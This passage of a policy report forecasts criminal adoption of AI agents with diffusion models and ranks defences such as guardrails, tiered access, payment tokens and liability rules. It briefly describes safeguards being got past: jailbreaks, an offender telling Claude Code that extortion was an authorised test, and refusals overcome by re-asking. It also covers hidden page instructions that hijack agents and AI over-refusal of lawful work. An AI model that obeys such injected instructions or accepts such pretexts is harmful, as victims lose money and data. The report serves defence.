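|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 35.6% | 29.3% |
| 5 | 60.6% | 42.7% |

Offenders overtake defenders after about 3.3 years, when both have reached 21% adoption. Defenders reach 10% about five months before offenders but reach 50% about 11 months after them. The adoption gap therefore depends on how much use counts as routine.

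The result is very sensitive to q. The next table changes only the offenders' q.

| Offenders' q | Offenders in year 2 | Offenders in year 5 | Offenders overtake defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3% | 14% | Never |
| 0.8 | 5% | 41% | Year 5.3 |
| 1.0 | 6% | 61% | Year 3.3 |
| 1.2 | 8% | 78% | Year 2.4 |

For consumer products, p averages about 0.03 and q about 0.38. The defenders in the example adopt much like ordinary buyers, while the offenders imitate each other more than twice as fast as usual. If mistrust and secrecy held offenders to an ordinary q, they would never catch up with defenders. The last three rows range only from 5% to 8% in year 2, and no study of offenders is nearly precise enough to tell them apart.

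Waiting for a little more data may not improve the forecast much. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass model to early data on the spread of home solar panels, before the curve had taken its S shape. The model's forecasts were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for the best alternative, which modelled each household's decision. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) lists three ways to set the parameters before sales data exist: asking experts, borrowing values from similar products, or starting with a range of plausible values and narrowing it as data arrive. For AI agents, the closest substitute for data on similar products is the record of earlier crimes.

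### Where the model breaks down

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, and eventual adopters may be a small part of the whole group. If only 30% of offenders ever find agents useful, the 61% in year 5 is 18% of all offenders. If 90% of defenders eventually adopt, the 43% in year 5 is 38% of all defenders, about twice the share of offenders.

Criminal services also make the number of adopters a poor measure of harm, because a specialist who runs agents for hundreds of customers counts as one adopter. Free tools can spread in sudden jumps, as ARTEX did after it disappeared from GitHub, and a model with constant p and q can't produce such jumps.

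The basic model assumes that nobody who adopts ever stops, but police arrest offenders and AI companies close their accounts. Langrené and colleagues describe a version that subtracts the people who stop:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − μF

Here μ is the rate at which users drop out. They can adopt again later, as a banned user can by opening a new account. If μ is 0.3 a year (an invented rate), the share of offenders using agents in the example levels off at 70% instead of 100%. The effect is proportionally larger in year 5, when 29% use agents instead of 61%, because each early user who drops out also leaves one fewer for others to copy. A ban in the first years of a technology should achieve more than the same ban later, provided the user doesn't return within days.

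Finally, AI agents keep changing, so someone who tried one in early 2025 and gave up may find that the next version works. Other versions of the forecasting model account for this by treating each generation as a new product that takes users from the last, or by letting p and q change as data come in. These versions need more data than the basic model does, and crime forecasters lack that data.

### Forecasts for four crimes

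The 13 phone, email and payment crimes dated earlier in this report had a median misuse lag of 8 years, which is a rough starting point for a forecast. Twelve of their exposure windows opened long enough ago to judge, and six of those closed within 11 years. Agents should become routine sooner than that in kinds of crime that already have victims and a way to cash out.

The forecasts below are judgements, not results from the Bass model. Each range should have about a two-in-three chance of containing the true figure. Lags are measured from November 2024, when Stein's record of agent tools begins. Misuse counts as routine once several unconnected groups use agents for the crime as part of their ordinary work.

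| Use of agents | Misuse lag | Routine misuse begins | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational fraud | 2–4 years | Late 2026 to late 2028 | 7–15 years |
| Account takeover | 1.5–3 years | Mid-2026 to late 2027 | 3–8 years |
| Ransomware | 2.5–5 years | Mid-2027 to late 2029 | 3–8 years |
| Money laundering | 4–9 years | Late 2028 to late 2033 | 4–12 years |

**Conversational fraud.** An agent could find victims, remember what each one said and steer them towards a payment. Scam businesses already have victims, staff and mule accounts, and the operators of at least one set of fake dating apps have used chatbots to hold the conversations. Hilt and McArdle expect agents to make some frauds profitable for the first time, because contacting thousands of people to find a few who will pay used to cost too much in wages. The exposure window is long because victims bear much of the loss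 and approve the payments themselves, which makes the fraud hard for a bank to recognise. Push payment fraud in Britain took 8 years to bring down, and even that decline is uncertain.

**Account takeover.** An agent obtains or tests stolen logins, gets into an account and looks for something worth taking. Skilled groups were already using agents with stolen login tokens in 2026, so the misuse lag may have ended for attacks on companies. Theft from ordinary people's accounts could take a year longer, because each account is worth less. The window should be shorter than for conversational fraud, because an email provider or bank can change its login checks for every customer at once. The closest precedent is SIM swapping in the United States, which had a window of 6 years.

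**Ransomware.** Agents can already break in and lock files, but a gang also has to negotiate, collect the ransom and unlock the files reliably enough that future victims expect to get theirs back if they pay. In JadePuffer's first attack, the agent never saved the key, so the files couldn't be unlocked. Professional gangs have people who do these jobs well, so they have less reason to hand the whole attack to an agent. Defenders also have a head start, because backups work whether a person or an agent runs the attack, and ransom payments were falling before agents became common.

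**Money laundering.** Ordinary software can already split cryptocurrency and move it through many addresses, so an agent adds little to that step. It could help more with opening accounts under false names and answering a bank's questions. But a gang can lose everything it has stolen through one mistake, and McQuade observed that successful criminals seldom change a method they trust. Banks and exchanges are a clear control point and have a legal duty to look for laundering, though they rarely bear the victims' losses. This is the least certain of the four forecasts, because launderers leave the fewest records.

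### Signs to watch

Customer support is a better sign that criminals are using a fraud agent than an advertisement is. A seller who offers instructions, updates and refunds expects customers to use the agent repeatedly and complain when it fails. A seller who only wants to collect money from curious beginners has little reason to offer support.

Prices can help forecast the lag if researchers track them over time. *The Bass Model*, a marketing text, describes a version of the equation in which price cuts speed up adoption. As a hypothetical example, if each 1% cut raised the speed by 2%, a 30% cut would make adoption 60% faster. But sellers also cut prices when nobody is buying, as forum members did with software they had written using AI. Falling prices are a warning of faster adoption only if sales or reviews are rising too.

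The most important sign is money that reaches the offender. For each crime, this would be more convincing than another demonstration of technical skill:

| Use of agents | Evidence that routine misuse is close |
|---|---|
| Conversational fraud | Scam businesses recruit fewer people to write to victims, but losses don't fall |
| Account takeover | Sellers offer steady supplies of working accounts and replace those that fail |
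| Ransomware | Several victims pay after attacks in which agents did most of the work |
| Money laundering | Launderers who use agents charge lower commissions and handle large sums |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggested in 2024 that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would be another sign that attackers were using AI effectively. This is a poor test by itself, because the number of recorded attacks can also rise when more people go online or when victims report attacks more often.

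### How earlier forecasts turned out

NCSC has published two forecasts specific enough to check. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and covered two years, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. Trend Micro makes predictions every year, and it named 2026 as the year cybercrime would become "fully industrialized" (Trend Micro, 2025).

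| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 2024: advanced uses of AI in attacks unlikely before 2025 | The best-documented cases date from 2025 and 2026 | Right |
| NCSC, 2024: little or no help with moving through a breached network | 54 of 832 accounts banned by Anthropic up to March 2026 used AI for this | Probably too low |
| NCSC, 2024: AI likely to add to the ransomware threat | Ransom payments fell in 2024 and 2025 | Impossible to tell |
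| NCSC, 2025: criminals will offer AI attack tools as a service | Some did, but skilled groups mostly used free or legitimate tools | Partly right |
| NCSC, 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | Agents ran most of several attacks in 2026 | Open, but doubtful |
| Trend Micro, 2025: crime fully industrialised in 2026 | People still chose most targets and handled the money | Too fast |

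The ransomware forecast shows why vague forecasts are hard to score. AI may have made ransomware worse while backups and arrests reduced it by more, and NCSC gave no measure that could separate these effects. NCSC also forecast that AI would raise the volume and impact of attacks. Its later *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* described criminals as using AI in this way, but this is weak confirmation because NCSC was repeating its own forecast in almost the same words.

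Better evidence supports NCSC's 2025 judgement that AI would have its biggest effect in finding and exploiting flaws. NCSC's head, Richard Horne, has since warned that attackers are already using AI this way at scale, according to The Record. Google also found a zero-day exploit that criminals had made with AI, which is independent evidence but only a single case.

Whether the forecast about automated attacks was right depends on what "advanced" means. JadePuffer's agent and those in the ARTEX campaign needed little supervision, but JadePuffer's agent got in through a known flaw. NCSC also expected that skilled people would need to stay involved, which was still true of most serious cases in 2026.

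Even if the forecast fails, it may not have been a bad one, because "unlikely" means a probability of about 25–35% on the scale that British intelligence analysts use. One way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does, while someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. One event can't show whether a forecaster is good, so judging NCSC would take dozens of forecasts with clear outcomes.

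Trend Micro's yearly predictions have been right about the direction of change but early about its timing. In *The Artificial Future*, its predictions for 2025, the company asked readers to imagine how far language models could scale up scams, but acknowledged that criminals' use of AI was still limited. In 2025, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI. That December, Trend Micro forecast that automated phishing and fraud would run continuously in the background, according to ITPro's *Trend Micro issues warning over rise of 'vibe crime'*.

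The company's researchers also use three rules to predict what criminals will adopt. ScamWatchHQ's *The rise of agentic AI* gives them as follows:

1. Criminals want an easy life.
2. A new method must pay much better than the alternatives.
3. Criminals prefer evolution to revolution.

Hilt and McArdle expect rapid adoption only when all three conditions hold, probably after one leading gang shows that agents are profitable. The rules explain much of what happened up to 2026. Forum members used AI for coding, which made familiar work easier, but largely ignored the idea of an automated criminal business. The rules also fit McArdle's view, reported in Team Cymru's *Cybercrime Doesn't Reinvent Itself. It Optimizes*, that criminals barely change even when technology does.

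The rules are weaker as forecasts because they include no numbers. Trend Micro can explain either slow or fast adoption afterward by whether agents pay well enough. To test the second rule, someone would have to state in advance how much more an agent must earn before criminals adopt it. However, Hilt and McArdle expect agents to spread as cryptocurrency did among ransomware gangs. That took about four years from Bitcoin's release, and the same lag for agents would end in late 2028.

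### Does fast AI progress make old lags a poor guide?

AI agents improve every few months, whereas phones and bank cards changed little from year to year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures this improvement by the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete by itself. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then finds the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

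In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the length would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. Actual progress was faster than even the second rate. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to 8 hours would take nearly two years, but within a year of Sonnet 4.5's release, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks of 8 hours or more.

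Six tasks are too few to estimate the new rate precisely, and AISI limited how much text each model could process, so the results understate what the models can do. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks on small company networks. Mythos Preview completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. Those networks had no active defences, and the model started with initial access, so the tests can't show how soon a criminal would profit from attacking a real company.

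Campedelli warns that technology may now change society much faster than criminologists are used to. The older crimes support this only mildly. Their median misuse lag fell from 8 years for the seven that used technology released before 2000 to 6.5 years for the six that used later technology.

Those lags often had little to do with the technology's capabilities. Business email compromise and SIM swapping were both possible long before they became routine, and a better model wouldn't have removed either delay. Better models can quickly make up for a shortage of skill, which is why the forecast lags for fraud and account takeover are well below the old median. They help much less with finding a trustworthy launderer or persuading a victim's bank to release the money.

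Defence lags may shrink less than misuse lags, because they depend on banks replacing systems, regulators writing rules and customers installing updates. Suppose that without agents, a crime would have a misuse lag of 8 years and a defence lag of 14, leaving an exposure window of 6 years. If agents cut the misuse lag to 2 years and the defence still arrives in year 14, the window doubles to 12 years. The defence would probably arrive somewhat sooner, since organisations tend to act once their losses grow.

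## Which design choices shorten the period of exposure?

Defenders could act before losses grow by building protection into agents and the services agents use. Criminologists call this approach situational crime prevention. It makes an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding where it happens, without trying to change the offender's character. Ronald Clarke and colleagues developed the idea at the British Home Office from the 1970s, and in 2003 Clarke and Derek Cornish grouped its 25 techniques under five aims.

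| Aim | Older example | Example for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Engine immobilisers | Guardrails, identity checks, quick patches |
| Raise the risk | Shop cameras | Account monitoring, agents that identify their operator |
| Cut the reward | Activation locks on phones | Spending limits, delays on unusual transfers |
| Reduce provocation | Keeping rival football fans apart | Withholding details of an attack until a fix is out |
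| Remove excuses | Signs that state the rules | Making security testers prove that the owner agreed |

Reducing provocation is relevant to computer crime because Cornish and Clarke include discouraging imitation under it, and imitation drove the thefts of Hyundais and Kias. Excuses matter because offenders give them to the model. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations told Claude Code that the attacks were authorised tests.

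A measure can change when the exposure window starts or when it ends. In the earlier invented example, misuse of the technology becomes routine in month 24 and an effective defence arrives in month 72. A barrier that delays routine misuse until month 36 shortens the window from 48 months to 36, but only if the defence still arrives in month 72. If banks and software makers start work only when they see losses, the defence arrives in month 84 and the window is 48 months again. Delaying misuse therefore helps most when defenders use the extra time.

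### Guardrails and account monitoring

Guardrails delay routine misuse by making it take more effort, and the evidence for this is specific to AI. Forum members complained that jailbreaks rarely lasted more than a week. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 hacking tasks in a test at the first prompt for ordinary users, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). A real offender would disguise the request, so the test is better evidence about beginners than about skilled attackers.

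Safeguards also block requests from lawful users. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. If Anthropic is right, more than half of the earlier blocks did not protect anyone.

Account monitoring raises the risk for offenders. The AI company looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations and closes the accounts responsible. Google, for example, disables malicious Gemini accounts as well as filtering individual requests. Monitoring can catch an offender whose requests each look innocent, but the company has to keep and examine customers' conversations to do it. Banned offenders can move to a stolen account, another company's model or an open-weight one.

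When a company publishes a threat report, its competitors can look for the same offender. Publishing has few drawbacks, though too much detail would teach the method to imitators, and naming customers would expose people banned by mistake. Nobody has measured whether these reports help other companies catch misuse sooner. Phone networks' shared list of stolen phones is a discouraging precedent, because thieves sent phones to countries whose networks hadn't joined.

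Guardrails and monitoring do little against conversational fraud, because the requests it involves often look harmless. They are more useful against hacking, where developers have also restricted who can use a model.

### Letting defenders go first

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, used it to search their own and open-source software. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations in June, many in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic was trying to give defenders a head start of about 6 to 12 months, because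 it expected other developers to have similar models within that time.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to widen access without handing over the model. A customer submits code it owns and receives a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't ask the model to write an attack. A person has to approve each patch.

In October Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets them out as follows.

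| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | 2 days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | 75 | 2 weeks |
| Specialized | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

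An individual needs government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its registration number. For Red Team Access, it also has to show evidence of its testing work and confirm that it runs background checks on staff. Extortion and physical damage stay banned at every level.

In April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), when Anthropic was admitting about 40 organisations. OpenAI's scheme has since become much like Anthropic's. It has had two levels since August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which makes some models refuse defensive work less often. Daybreak Red, which is only for organisations, allows more advanced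 testing.

Approved access takes effect only after an administrator switches it on, and OpenAI keeps normal safeguards on its newest general models for Blue users. GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest hacking model, requires a separate approval even for Red members. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of customers have it. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets, so there is a second safeguard if a tester's agent starts to exceed them.

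A user's access level changes what the models will do. In the test with 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked 46 for people with Defense Access. With Red Team Access, it blocked none and completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. In OpenAI's own test of writing exploits, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused every task, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

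At the higher levels, the identity check is almost the only barrier, so an offender who steals an approved account gets almost full access. Anthropic makes organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will not accept long-lived keys. The ShinyHunters affiliates ran attacks through one victim's AI account for about three weeks. Replacing the key every seven days would have cut them off within a week unless they could also steal the new one.

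### What the head start has produced

The Hacker News reports that Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source software verified another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes scans of more than 30,000 codebases, in which people marked over 70,000 findings as fixed and software classified another 500,000 as fixed. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports 948 working exploits for flaws in Linux, compared with 166 from an earlier OpenAI model with the same equipment.

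Companies that own their code have fixed it quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, credits Mozilla with fixing 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and customers of Anthropic's scanning product with patching more than 2,100 in three weeks. Volunteers who maintain open-source software were much slower. They had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to send fewer reports. Most of the flaws were still within the usual 90 days for a fix.

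Six months later the backlog was worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of open-source flaws, which listed 37,966 findings on 2 November and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes, or nearly 800 findings for each fix. The record is clearly missing some fixes, because VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic elsewhere. But even with several times as many fixes, most of the listed flaws would remain unfixed.

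VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of those 442 flaws, and suspects that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. We can't tell from that count whether it did. Attackers exploited about 0.8% of serious new flaws in 2025. At that rate, 442 flaws would produce three or four cases on average, and two or fewer about one time in three by chance. The count would also be low if owners patched in time, as Anthropic would hope.

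Early access should help defenders protect themselves effectively sooner, but so far there is good evidence only that it speeds up the search. It has been useful against fraud at least once, when Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

The schemes put defenders outside them at a disadvantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that two companies now help decide which security firms can compete. Individuals have a harder time than companies. OpenAI checks their identity and whether they use hardware security keys, and one user complained in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that a fault had erased their approval and that they were then found ineligible under the new check. Attackers are likely to move to organisations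 that no scheme covers, such as small firms with old software.

### What an open-weight release gives away

All of these controls depend on the developer running the model. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive suspending all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company can carry out such an order for a closed model because people reach it through computers run by the company or its partners. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can find and delete every copy.

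AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the developer also can't strengthen the safeguards later. The built-in safeguards may be weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

The protection a closed model offers lasts only until an open-weight model matches it. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI gives other estimates in *Open-weight models* and *How far behind are open models?*, the second of which compares 17 benchmarks.

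| Estimate | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private tests | 8–10 |

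Open models look closer to closed models on public tests, possibly because their developers have trained them for those tests. AISI's two estimates suggest the gap in hacking ability narrowed, but its July comparison doesn't show how soon an open model will match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

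Half a year is short compared with the time defenders took to catch up with older crimes, which was 12 years in the fastest case. Defenders could patch a website in half a year, but not replace a country's routers. Open models are also cheap. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek completed less of the attack.

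Withholding a model's weights delays routine misuse, but it also limits lawful use. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers can examine how the model works. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

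A single developer's restraint has limited value if a competitor releases something similar a month later. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may not prevent hacking skills either, because Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's to its general ability to write and reason about code, which customers also want.

### Knowing whose agent it is

Banks, shops and websites can protect themselves whichever model an offender runs, for example by requiring agents to identify themselves. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, the operator of a shopping agent registers a public key. The agent signs each visit to a shop with the matching secret key, and the signature covers the shop's address and the time, so nobody can copy it and use it elsewhere. The shop checks the signature to find out which company operates the agent.

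A signature shows who operates an agent but not whether its user is honest. Fraudsters' agents will not sign, and will pretend to be a person with a browser. Signatures therefore help only if shops and banks treat unsigned automation with more suspicion, much as email authentication spread only after Google and Yahoo demanded it. Nobody has shown that signatures reduce crime by AI agents. Evidence from email suggests that offenders would register respectable-looking operators or take over someone else's agent.

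Linking the agent to its owner as well would make an offender easier to trace, but a shop could then follow a named person's browsing. A safer design would let the operator hold the owner's name and disclose it only under a legal order. Identification also gives platforms power over competitors, because a platform that can recognise a rival's agent can block it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

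### Paying through an agent

An agent that knows a customer's card number can spend the money anywhere, including at a shop whose web page contains hidden instructions for it. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol to avoid this. It went live in the United States in September 2025, when people began buying from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. A purchase works like this:

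1. The agent sends the shop the chosen item and the delivery address. The shop replies with the delivery options, tax and total price.
2. The customer sees the total, picks a card and confirms the purchase.
3. The payment company that holds the card details issues a token, a stand-in for the card number. It works only at that shop, up to a maximum amount and until a set time.
4. The agent passes the token to the shop, which runs its usual fraud checks and accepts or refuses the order.
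5. The shop charges the token through its payment company and confirms the order. It remains responsible for delivery and refunds.

If a malicious page deceives the agent after step 3, the agent can lose at most the approved amount, at the approved shop. A stolen token is of little use, for the same reason that a copied chip-card code is useless. The customer gives up some convenience because someone has to be there to confirm.

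Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from September 2025, covers purchases an agent makes while the customer is away. The customer signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy and on what conditions, such as two concert tickets for under $200, and the shop signs its offer. The bank can then see that an agent was involved, and in a dispute everyone can compare the purchase with the mandate. Several companies also learn more about what the customer wanted than they would from an ordinary card payment.

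Both designs protect honest customers from a confused or hijacked agent. They do much less against scams, because a deceived customer will sign a mandate for a fake investment, just as victims of push payment fraud enter their own passcodes. The experience with chip cards suggests that offenders would shift to such scams. Nobody has published a comparison of fraud with and without mandates, so their effect on crime is untested.

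### Limits, delays and automatic updates

Spending limits make theft less rewarding. The caps on M-Pesa transfers and contactless payments restricted how much a thief could take at once, and the same rule would work on an agent, which can otherwise make hundreds of payments while its owner sleeps. Offenders would respond by splitting the sum into smaller payments. Victims of romance scams in Britain already make almost ten payments on average, so a limit needs to cover the total over a week or a month. People buying a car or paying a builder would need a way to raise the limit, but a fraudster can also talk a victim through raising it.

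Delaying a payment gives the victim, a relative or the bank time to notice fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The evidence again comes from older technology. British banks added delays and improved detection at the same time, so nobody knows how much of the fall in fraud was due to the delays.

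Holding risky payments also delays lawful ones. Suppose a bank handles a million transfers a day, 100 of them fraudulent, and holds the 5,000 it rates riskiest. If it catches 60 frauds, it also delays 4,940 lawful payments, about 82 for each fraud. That may be acceptable for a first payment to a stranger but not for wages. Fraudsters would move to instant methods such as cryptocurrency, or spend weeks building enough trust that the victim still believes them after a four-day hold.

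Automatic patching removes the wait for customers to act, a delay that held back Hyundai's anti-theft update. A browser can update itself overnight. But AI has made even a short wait dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the code for the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Makers of open-source software therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, as well as the time customers take to install it.

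Owners give up some control to automatic updates, and one bad update can crash millions of computers, as CrowdStrike's did. Letting AI write patches unchecked is also risky. The Hacker News cites Veracode research in which about 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk. People can still review automatic updates and send them to a few machines first. Attackers would then concentrate on devices that no longer get updates, and on deceiving people.

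### Who should bear the loss?

Few companies will install any of these measures if someone else bears the loss. Economists who study law have long argued that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Britain's reimbursement rule for push payment fraud followed that principle, and measured fraud of this type fell in the rule's first year.

The law on AI agents is still unsettled. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that case involved a company's own system and an innocent mistake. If a customer's agent reads a malicious page and pays a fraudster, the customer authorised the agent but not that payment, and refund rules written for people don't obviously cover it.

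New EU product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026 and count software, including AI, as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money that a victim sends to a fraudster, so they give AI companies little new reason to prevent fraud.

Making AI developers pay for every crime committed with their models would be hard to administer, because victims rarely know which model an offender used and an open-weight model may have no operator to bill. But a developer can reasonably bear the loss when its own agent ignores a limit the customer set. Banks and payment companies are better placed to bear losses from deception, because the money passes through them regardless of which software wrote the messages.

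Making banks liable for fraud has drawbacks. A bank that must refund victims may close the accounts of people who merely look risky, and careful customers pay higher fees to cover other customers' carelessness. Some fraud will also move to payments the rule doesn't cover, as may have happened with transfers from Britain to other countries.

### Don't determined offenders get through anyway?

Every barrier described here has a way around it, but barriers can still reduce crime because most offenders are not very determined. In 1980, West Germany began issuing on-the-spot fines to motorcyclists without helmets, so someone who stole a motorcycle on impulse, without a helmet, now attracted attention. Thieves could have avoided this by carrying a helmet, but Pat Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and David Elliott showed in 1989 that motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986,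 while car thefts rose by only about 6,000.

Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention in 2009. They found displacement in 26% of the cases they could check, and in 27% the benefit spread to unprotected places or targets. Most of those studies concern streets and shops. An online fraudster can change targets without travelling, so displacement may well be more common with agents.

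For mass fraud, the effect of friction depends on profit margins. Suppose an agent holds 5,000 conversations with strangers at 10 cents each, and one in a thousand brings in $200 (invented figures). The fraudster spends $500 to take in $1,000, leaving a profit of $500. TRM Labs found a seller offering a fake face for identity checks at about $500. If monitoring forced the fraudster to buy a new one after every 5,000 conversations, that expense would eliminate the profit, even if the identity check never stopped anyone. The same expense would matter little to an extortionist who demands $75,000 from a company.

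Friction mostly limits crimes that depend on high volume, as filters limited spam. It won't stop spies or the best extortion gangs, and an offender who gets through can sell the result to others. Sellers who depend on a commercial model can still be cut off, though, as Google could disable the accounts behind Xanthorox. An open-weight model removes that weakness, so the value of every other measure a developer takes depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind commercial ones.

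### Ranking the choices

This ranking is a judgement of how much each choice would shorten the period of exposure to crime by AI agents, taking into account how good the evidence is and what lawful users would lose.

| Rank | Choice | Date it mainly moves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Placing losses on those who can prevent them | Effective defence | Inferred from bank transfers and phone cloning |
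| 2 | Limits and delays on unusual payments | Both | Inferred from payment systems |
| 3 | Automatic patching | Effective defence | Inferred from cars and ordinary software |
| 4 | Guardrails with account monitoring | Routine misuse | Tested on AI |
| 5 | Giving defenders a model first | Effective defence | Tested on AI for finding flaws, not for reducing crime |
| 6 | Identity checks for risky abilities | Routine misuse | Tested on AI, by the developers |
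| 7 | Withholding weights of strong hacking models | Routine misuse | Lag measured on AI, effect on crime untested |
| 8 | Payment tokens and signed mandates | Effective defence | Inferred from chip cards; mandates untested |
| 9 | Identifying agents and their owners | Effective defence | Inferred from email, where it did little against fraud |
| 10 | Sharing threat reports | Both | Untested |

The top three choices work whichever model the offender uses, so they will remain useful when open-weight models catch up. Liability ranks first because it gives banks a reason to adopt limits and delays, and to keep improving them after offenders adapt. The choices tested on AI rank lower because the tests measured refusals or flaws found, and because the advantage these choices give may last only months.

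Early access would rank above guardrails if open-source maintainers had enough people to fix what the models find. Mandates might also rank higher once agents make a large share of purchases, since hijacking them could then become a common way to steal. The ranking also depends on the crime. Automatic patching ranks first against ransomware but is nearly irrelevant to a romance scam, where delaying the payment may be the last chance to stop the loss.
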